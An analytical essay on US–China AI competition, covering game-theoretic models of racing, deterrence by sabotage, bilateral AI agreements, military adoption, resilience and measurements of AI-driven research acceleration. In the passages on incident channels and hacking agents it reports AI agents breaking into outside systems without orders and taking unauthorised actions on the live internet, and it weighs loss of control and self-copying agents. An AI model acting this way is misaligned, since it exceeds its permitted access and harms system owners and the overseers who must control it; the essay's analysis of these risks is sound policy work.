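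The wartime comparison is only partly encouraging, because the United States got its weapon but spent more than two years racing a rival that had stopped competing. American scientists raced because they feared a German bomb. By 1942 Germany had given up on building one during the war, but the Allies did not find this out until late 1944. Experts also disagree about whether the Chinese government is racing for AGI or mainly wants to spread existing AI through its economy and armed forces.

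### The Pentagon's acceleration strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a strategy for what his department calls military AI dominance (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the administration's current name for the Department of Defense. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), the strategy was one of three coordinated memoranda, and Hegseth followed them with a speech three days later.

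Hegseth wants the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so a supplier cannot forbid a military application that the law permits. Hegseth also gave seven projects six months to produce a first demonstration. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents to help commanders, from planning a campaign to striking a target. GenAI.mil offers leading models to three million military and civilian staff.

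Another project, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years". If it worked, it would narrow the gap that worries Generous and colleagues, between slow military programmes and fast science. A timescale of hours may be realistic for changing software, but not for producing a missile.

The strategy asserts only part of the argument for getting there first. Hegseth claims that commercial AI is advancing at an accelerating pace, that AI will redefine military affairs over the next decade, and that the United States must build on an existing lead. He mentions neither AGI nor self-improvement, and he refers to adversaries without naming China. He expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future", in which the side that learns and updates faster stays ahead, whereas Aschenbrenner describes a race that ends when somebody wins. An official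 who thinks AGI is fifty years away could endorse Hegseth's memo, though its classified annexes may go further.

In the strategy's most disputed line, Hegseth tells the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research means getting a system to do what its operators intend. He offers no evidence for the comparison and applies it to every use, though it is much harder to accept for an agent that helps to select targets than for software that drafts supply requests.

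Since then, President Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, have come closer to the winner-takes-all view. Trump told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins", using the official abbreviation for super intelligence (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The same day, Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither remark commits the government to a programme like the one the commission proposed.

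### When racing is the best reply

Precautions that alarm a rival can create a security dilemma, in which each side responds with precautions of its own and both may end up worse off. In the invented example below, the United States and China each choose whether to race for advanced AI or hold back. Each cell shows the outcome's value to the United States first, then its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
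|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| United States races | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if both held back.

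A promise to hold back would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that commitment problems can cause wars between governments that would both prefer a settlement. A government that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength later, so the other may fight while it still has a chance.

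Now suppose that winning alone is worth only 4, because a rushed system might fail or escape control. If China holds back, the United States does better by holding back too, getting 6 instead of 4. If China races, the United States still does better by racing. This is an assurance game, in which each country will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. With these numbers, each must think the other is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. If winning alone is worth 5, the threshold rises to two-thirds.

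Inspection can make an agreement possible even when winning alone is worth 8. If China spots a secret American programme early, it can join the race, and the United States gets 2 instead of 8. If China has a better than one-in-three chance of spotting the programme in time, cheating gets the United States less on average than the 6 it would get by keeping the agreement.

In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published essays by six experts on this contest, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Much of their disagreement is over the numbers in the table. Miles Brundage makes the main objection, that racing may create the danger it is supposed to prevent. Competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and he sees this happening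 already in commercial AI. If he is right, racing is worth less to everyone, including the winner.

Fearon expects nuclear-armed states to remain able to destroy one another, so even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear rival. That makes winning less valuable and losing less terrible. However, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. If the Chinese leadership thinks that an American lead would be fatal, it will behave as though the 0 in the table were much lower, even if Fearon is right.

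Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. She argues that a faster and more open race would shorten that period and give everyone a common understanding of the risks. But her argument depends on openness as well as speed, and governments in a race have strong reasons to hide their progress. A fast, secret race would involve the haste that Brundage fears and still leave governments unsure of their rivals' progress.

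Advocates of racing can reply to Brundage that if China is racing, American restraint doesn't make Chinese laboratories more careful and leaves the United States with the worst outcome in the table. This defeats the case for unilateral restraint, but it is no argument against joint restraint if each government can find out what the other is doing.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) starts from much the same view of the stakes but recommends a different policy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, a comparison Amadori and colleagues quote. Because the stakes are so high, Hendrycks and his co-authors argue, no great power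 would wait for a rival to succeed. It would sabotage the project, with options ranging from hidden cyber attacks to bombing data centres. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They also reject an American Manhattan Project for AI, arguing that China would notice it and try to stop it.

In the table, the threat reduces the value of racing alone, because a country that expects sabotage before it can win has less reason to try. If it works well, the threat would keep both countries from racing for dominance without requiring either to trust the other.

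The threat can work only if governments can detect a bid for dominance. Large data centres are visible from space and use a great deal of power, but a better training method might exist only in a few researchers' files. False alarms are also a serious problem. Suppose that a rival makes a real bid in 5 per cent of years, and that an intelligence service notices 90 per cent of real bids but also raises the alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about a third of its alarms would be genuine, so a government that struck at every alarm would mostly be attacking ordinary research.

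Governments also need to tell one another what would provoke a strike. A ban on "bids for dominance" is too vague, because a company that trains a larger model may only want more customers. A limit on computing power is easier to state, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a limit that is safe in 2026 may be too loose by 2028. A limit on how much AI research is done by AI systems would be closer to what governments fear, but outsiders could hardly measure how much the systems do.

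The strike has to do lasting damage without starting a war. Developers save copies of a model while they train it, so an attack that ruins a training run might delay them by only days. Destroying the data centre would delay them much longer, but would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power. Suppose falling behind is worth 0, as in the table. A successful strike returns both countries to an even race, worth 2, but a strike may instead start a war, worth minus 20. Striking is then better than waiting only if the chance of war is below about 9 per cent. If a government expects falling behind to mean subjugation and values it at minus 10, the limit rises to about 55 per cent.

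The strongest objection to this strategy is that it may start the war it is meant to prevent. A government's threat to strike is most credible when it is terrified of losing, but it will then also accept a grave risk of war. Brundage warns that a state which thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Mueller adds that the victim of covert sabotage may not know who did it, which weakens the threat of retaliation and raises the chance of punishing the wrong country.

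Supporters can reply that governments will consider sabotage with or without a written doctrine, and that discussing the limits beforehand is safer than discovering them in a crisis. They can add that sabotage does not always lead to war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which came to light in 2010 and most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. It also replaced the machines, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Stuxnet is therefore evidence that sabotage can delay a weaker country, but the strategy needs it to achieve much more between the United States and China.

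Mueller's essay describes more ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. A government can protect its facilities so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by being open or sharing technology. Protecting facilities can make it harder to reassure rivals, because a hidden and hardened data centre looks more like a bid for dominance.

In an essay of 22 November 2026, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Deterring China would not remove that danger. If he is right, a government might have reason to stop its own project as well as its rival's.

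### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Negotiated limits would avoid the need for threats. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which differ mainly in whether they call the technology AI or super intelligence. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had led the first exchange that month, and officials set the next for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that meeting took place.

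The incident channel addresses a real problem, because OpenAI's agents have broken into outside systems without orders, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A call might help, but only if the caller knows what happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. The September statements do not define an incident.

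Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" but, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes, gave no details. The announcement was a change from September, when Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted him as wanting to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

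Bessent was a little more specific, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

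Even if its text were completed, the agreement would cover how armed forces use AI, not how quickly companies develop it. Compliance would also be hard to check. An inspector who examines a drone cannot easily see whether its software waits for a person's approval, and the same model might plan deliveries for a shop or an army. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that proper inspection would expose a country's military and commercial secrets.

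One proposal is for leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from rich markets. The cartel would make some rules on military use easier to enforce, but it would help less against a bid for AGI, because the dangerous system might be civilian until its owner decided to use it as a weapon.

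Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In VOA's report on the incident channel, the former White House official Chris McGuire says one reason is that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has little wish to halt the race, and the leader fears that any pause would let its rival catch up.

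### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei's September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" tried to combine restraint with a lead over China. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. But he accepted that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead allowed, so he also wanted to make that lead as large as possible. If a country is nine months ahead and works at half speed for a year while its rival does not slow down, it has three months left and must rebuild its lead before it can slow down for that long again.

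This is the most persuasive safety argument for racing. A leader that is well ahead has time to test a system properly, which it may not dare to do if its rival is level with it. Aschenbrenner would use a lead in a similar way. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of the technology. The commitment problem applies fully here, because China would have to trust a country that no longer had anything to fear from breaking its promise.

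In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. None of them had a clear answer. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, she writes, yet commentators keep saying that China is catching up or about to win. She attributes this to anxiety, which leads people to focus on selective evidence, such as Chinese ambitions that have not yet produced results. If fear determines how large a lead the United States thinks it needs, that requirement will grow whenever its actual lead does.

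The measures that widen the lead also make agreement harder. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent sees no conflict between competing for the lead and agreeing on human control of weapons, and he may be right about a narrow rule on military use. A joint slowdown would be different because each government would have to believe that the other was not using the pause to get ahead.

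Some American politicians would slow down without waiting for a lead or for China to do the same. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. That makes sense if the main danger is loss of control, which would threaten Americans whichever country's laboratory caused it. It is much riskier if the system can be controlled and China builds it anyway. A government that wants to keep the option of slowing down could at least decide now which tests it would use to measure its lead and how many months' lead would be enough. If it decides later, a new Chinese model could give it a reason to require a longer lead.

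## The case for fielding existing AI and strengthening general resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that institutions take a long time to turn new technology into results. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. This view conflicts with the case for racing, which assumes that a country with better AI models will soon have stronger armed forces. Defence analysts with an outlook like Narayanan and Kapoor's want armed forces to make wide use of the AI that already works, and see planning around AGI as a distraction. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning, because it is useful whatever AI turns into.

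### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They expect capabilities to increase indefinitely. But a model that could run a bank's payments has no power over money until the bank connects it to the accounts. The bank can cap each payment, log every step and have a person approve the unusual ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit a system's power in these ways than depend on training it to have the right aims.

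They also expect adoption to be slow, because organisations have to change before they benefit from a technology. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity hardly raised measured productivity. Factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and train workers differently.

Caution slows adoption further, and a recent case from hospitals shows why. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test scores partly reflected what doctors already knew. Target-recognition software could fail in the same way if its developers tested it only on images that analysts had cropped around a known target.

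Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and has its own dynamics. War can also speed up adoption, as it has with drones in Ukraine. Applying their timescale of decades to armed forces therefore requires separate evidence.

### From a model to a military advantage

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn made the military version of the argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. According to AllMind's summary of their essay, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, they consider superintelligence unlikely in the near term and want the United States to spread existing AI through government and industry, as China is doing. An article in Lawfare points out that governments should choose different policies if AGI will arrive even ten years later than the 2027 forecasts. Armed forces that had reorganised for AGI in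 2027 would have spent those ten years making poor use of what they had.

Suppose an army wants to use a new model to find enemy vehicles in drone video. The army needs footage of those vehicles in all weathers and under camouflage, some of which may be on classified systems that the developer cannot access. It also needs a data link that withstands jamming, or a model small enough to run on the drone. Testers have to measure how often the model mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher, and crews have to learn when to doubt the model's results.

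Commanders must then change their procedures. If finding a target takes 20 minutes and approving a strike takes an hour, a model that finds targets ten times faster cuts the total only from 80 minutes to 62. The army gains even less if it is short of shells.

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) identifies eight such bottlenecks in a case study of autonomous drones. He draws on his service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American officials, Ukrainian soldiers, companies and academics. Aaron Estes, a security company executive and former intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and trusted use. Executives like Estes have products to sell, but Horowitz and Radha Iyengar Plumb, who used to run the Pentagon's AI office, describe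 much the same problem in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025). They describe large organisations whose impressive pilot projects do not spread.

Contracts can also make it harder for the military to field existing AI. The Cipher Brief notes that OpenAI's contract gives the Pentagon access to its models only through the cloud, so the military cannot build them into weapons or equipment used in the field. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, but it refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

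The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over Chinese models at three to seven months. That lead has little military value by itself if armed forces need years to absorb a model. Hegseth's rule that the newest models must reach users within 30 days shortens only the first step of that process. An article in War on the Rocks warns that without new policies, trained staff and infrastructure, adoption will stay confined to a few early-adopter offices.

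### Maven and GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to have software search drone video, because its analysts could not keep up. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which grew out of that effort. By April 2026, Pentagon leaders had ordered officials to make the system a programme of record, a formal programme with an established place in the budget. Use of the system and spending on it have surged this year, largely because of that order, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

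It took about nine years from the launch of Project Maven to an order for a permanent programme. That overstates the delay in using the technology, since military units worked with versions of Maven long before 2026 and the early software did far less. But formal status affects the slowest steps, because a commander has little reason to retrain a headquarters around software that may lose its funding next year. The programme's leadership was also unclear after the order. The Pentagon named a new director in August, but by late November a source told Vincent that she had left, and spokespeople would not confirm who held the post.

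GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, is the best evidence that adoption can be fast. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the platform opened 54 days after the order to build it. Within roughly six months it had 1.7 million active users, more than 42 per cent of the defence workforce.

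Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that making a tool available is not the same as changing how people work, a distinction they draw in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). GenAI.mil's users had processed about 11 million documents, or roughly one per person per month. That figure excludes other uses, and the 100,000 custom AI agents they built suggest that some offices are changing their routines. But an office assistant can spread quickly because its mistakes usually do little harm, so Maven is a better guide to how long a ministry will need to adopt software that helps choose targets.

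### What resilience consists of

Most of the measures that make a country resilient are familiar, and attacks carried out without AI show how they work. Backups let an organisation rebuild what an attacker destroys if the attacker cannot reach them, which is a reason to keep a copy offline. In 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped out almost every copy of the directory that controlled access to the shipping company Maersk's network. One copy survived in Ghana, only because a power cut had happened to take it offline.

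Segmentation divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily enter the next. If a ministry splits 10,000 computers into twenty equal segments, an intruder who gets into one segment reaches 500 machines instead of all of them.

Manual fallback means being able to run a system without its computers. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could not have restored power this way if the hackers had destroyed the transformers, which is why spare parts matter. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a replacement can take more than a year.

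Faster patching closes holes the defender already knows about. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry worm two months before the worm struck in May 2017, but many organisations, including parts of Britain's health service, had not installed it.

Like a capabilities-based requirement, these measures work whoever the attacker is, so they don't depend on a forecast about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so they prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions about AI are wrong.

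How much the ministry should spend on resilience, however, depends on what AI can do. Suppose attackers take 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and the ministry installs the fix in 20, with ten days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the ministry is exposed for 18 days and may need a much more expensive patching system. It can start with cheap improvements while experts argue about AI, but it needs a view on AI's capabilities to decide when to stop spending.

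Fielding AI can also undermine resilience. Officers who plan with AI every day get less practice at planning without it, so they become less able to do so if the AI fails. *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines the effect on military judgement. In April 2026 CNAS also warned that general-purpose models are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, so a force must defend each one it adopts. Regular exercises with the AI switched off would help officers maintain their planning skills and show how much those skills have weakened.

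### Attackers who do not wait

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change work slowly, but not that its dangers will be as manageable. Kapoor and Narayanan replied to his essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in May 2026. They concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for slow organisational adoption. A criminal with a hacking agent needs no budget line, doctrine or training course. In 2026 such agents went from laboratory tests to real systems within months. In 10 of 122 runs of one British government test, quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier, they took unauthorised action on the live internet.

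Skill at hacking also weakens the distinction between capability and power. The bank in the earlier example controls its model by limiting what it can access, but a system that is good enough at breaking into networks can gain access it was never given.

Kapoor and Narayanan have become more cautious about cyber attacks without giving up their thesis. In 2025 they wrote that advances in finding software flaws automatically tend to favour defenders. A year later they said that AI might upset the balance, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk. They want experts to use AI to look for weaknesses there before attackers do, and they support rewards for people who report flaws. They still oppose licensing regimes for models, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones and restrictions would gain little time. The titles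 in *At a glance*, a list of their main essays up to August 2026, show no reversal.

The Council on Foreign Relations lists another article by Horowitz and Kahn, *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, published in February 2026. Its title suggests a new concern, that armed forces are adopting AI faster than governments can agree on rules for it. This concern is compatible with their earlier view that adoption matters more than AGI.

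Resilience also depends on a government's ability to carry it out, because it takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for being good at this, and they regard that weakness as a reason to improve ordinary government. But restricting a few AI companies takes much less effort, and a ministry cannot count on protection that hospitals and power companies have yet to install.

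Some measures fall outside general resilience. If an AI agent went out of control in a commercial data centre, backups would help its victims recover, but someone would still need the legal authority to order the data centre to shut it down. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of emergency powers. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm is shown, burdens those who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

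A shutdown power need not do much of this. A legislature could pass it in the ordinary way, require evidence of an attack in progress, and limit each order to the machines involved. Such a law would be useful now against criminals who rent servers. One precedent is the court order that let the FBI remove Chinese state hackers' malware from hundreds of American routers in the winter of 2023–24. But a procedure that takes weeks or applies only within one country might be adequate for infected routers and useless against an AI agent that copies itself abroad within hours. A government would have reason to seek a faster power only if it believed such an agent was at least plausible.

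### Agreement and disagreement with hedging

People who want to hedge against advanced AI can support most of this programme. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of "no regret" policies includes early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and more technical expertise in government, all close to what Mitre asked for. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, rejects their thesis but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, because a country facing an abnormal technology must not slow its defences.

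Governments could come to regret following some of their recommendations. They favour open-weight models and competition between AI companies, but acknowledge that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. In their 2025 guide they add that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, and that if it is wrong, it is probably completely wrong. Even their supporters therefore have good reason to fund a small hedge.

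They would still disagree with Mitre and Bengio about how much of a ministry's attention and money should go to AGI. A minister who spends a day rehearsing the response to a rogue superintelligence has one less day to work on ammunition or hospital networks. Someone who wants to hedge would fund a small permanent team to prepare for loss of control over AI, even if the team had no other work, whereas a sceptic would give the job to an existing cyber unit and expand it only if the evidence improved.

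The disagreement about institutions is harder to settle by compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor want several regulators, and control as close as possible to a system's users. Those who fear superintelligence want a central authority that can stop a dangerous project quickly. If a defence ministry runs all its software on one model, it can withdraw that model everywhere with a single order, but an enemy who finds a flaw in it can attack every unit at once. Using several models from different suppliers limits the damage from any one flaw, but the ministry needs more people to test them and more time to shut them all down.

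## How soon AI could improve itself, and how much warning there would be

Aschenbrenner's case for racing and Narayanan and Kapoor's case for expecting slow change both depend partly on whether AI can speed up its own development. AI systems already help build their successors. A defence planner needs to know whether this help will keep accelerating research, and how much time a government would have between the first warning signs and a threat.

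### When the loop sustains itself

AI companies improve their models by using more chips and by finding methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. A more capable model can help researchers find the next method. But the easy discoveries usually come first, and industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort just to keep progress steady. For AI progress to keep accelerating, each gain must speed up research enough to offset the rising difficulty of the next one.

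Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this condition as a product of three numbers, here called *r*, *e* and *c*:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

The return to research, *r*, is the long-run percentage growth in the efficiency of methods for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort. The feedback from AI, *e*, is the proportional rise in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. The third number, *c*, measures how much an improvement in the efficiency of methods raises that score. If the company adds no staff or chips, progress speeds up when the product of *r*, *e* and *c* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

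Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put *c* at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

Crossing the threshold by a small margin would speed up progress gradually, not cause a sudden jump. Suppose a company has just doubled its efficiency in 12 months and now stops adding staff and chips. With *r* at 1, it needs twice the research effort for the next doubling to be as fast. If each point adds 9 per cent, compounded continuously, the 4.5 points raise effort 1.5 times. The product is then about 0.6, and the next two doublings take 16 and 21 months. If each point adds 18 per cent, effort rises 2.25 times, the product is about 1.2, and the next two doublings take 10.7 and 9.5 months.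 Five years after the start of the first doubling, the company would have made between three and four doublings at 9 per cent and about seven at 18 per cent.

The 9 per cent is the paper's rough estimate for recent years. It is based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the effect, which would put the true figure further below the threshold, but they also think the effect of each point is growing.

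Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining also depends heavily on *r*. The estimates they cite for yearly efficiency gains across the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold. If the tenfold figure is right and research inputs only triple, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying the numbers a government should ask companies for than for showing which side of the threshold those companies are on.

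Even a loop above the threshold can stall. Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost 50 each, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper but cannot help with the other. The total falls from 100 to 55, and further improvements to the first step can save at most 5 more. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt, which a shortage of data or of chips for experiments could also end. They think an acceleration in tasks that are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a general one. This gives defence ministries another reason to worry first about malicious software and code-breaking.

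In public statements, "recursive self-improvement" can mean very different things. METR (2026), a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, points out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth ever faster, or for AI that improves itself without people. A company that says it has reached recursive self-improvement may therefore mean only that AI is helping with its AI research.

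### What the measurements can show

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that it doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. But the best models have reached the limit of METR's tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, about as much as METR could measure without new tasks. If the horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours, it would reach 128 hours, or about three working weeks, after a year, but METR would need longer tasks to confirm it.

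Nobody knows what horizon would let AI replace a company's programmers, either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

The tasks in such tests also have clear right answers, unlike much real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks and found that the length of task AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. It also fell behind the scenario of rapid self-improvement in *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong.

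Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures AI's contribution to AI research more directly. It gives the share of the company's AI research that its Claude models "lead", meaning Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90 per cent of the work. It did none of the research fully autonomously.

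Anthropic produced these figures about its own work, using its own model, Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages from July. Claude then studied how people had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. The rise may look steeper than the underlying change, because many tasks could have moved just over the line between close direction and supervision. The share of tasks also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and nobody did the rest any faster, a project would still take three quarters as long.

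Until November 2026, evidence about Anthropic's overall research speed also came mostly from the company. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

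Anthropic then gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

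The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double their figure for an earlier model a few months before. If research effort did double between those two models, the gain would pass the 15 per cent threshold provided the newer model was less than about 4.5 points ahead. However, METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to run.

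METR also gives reasons why the main estimate could be wrong. An index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more research tasks. A doubled pace also does not show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic was still adding computing power.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern,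 but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

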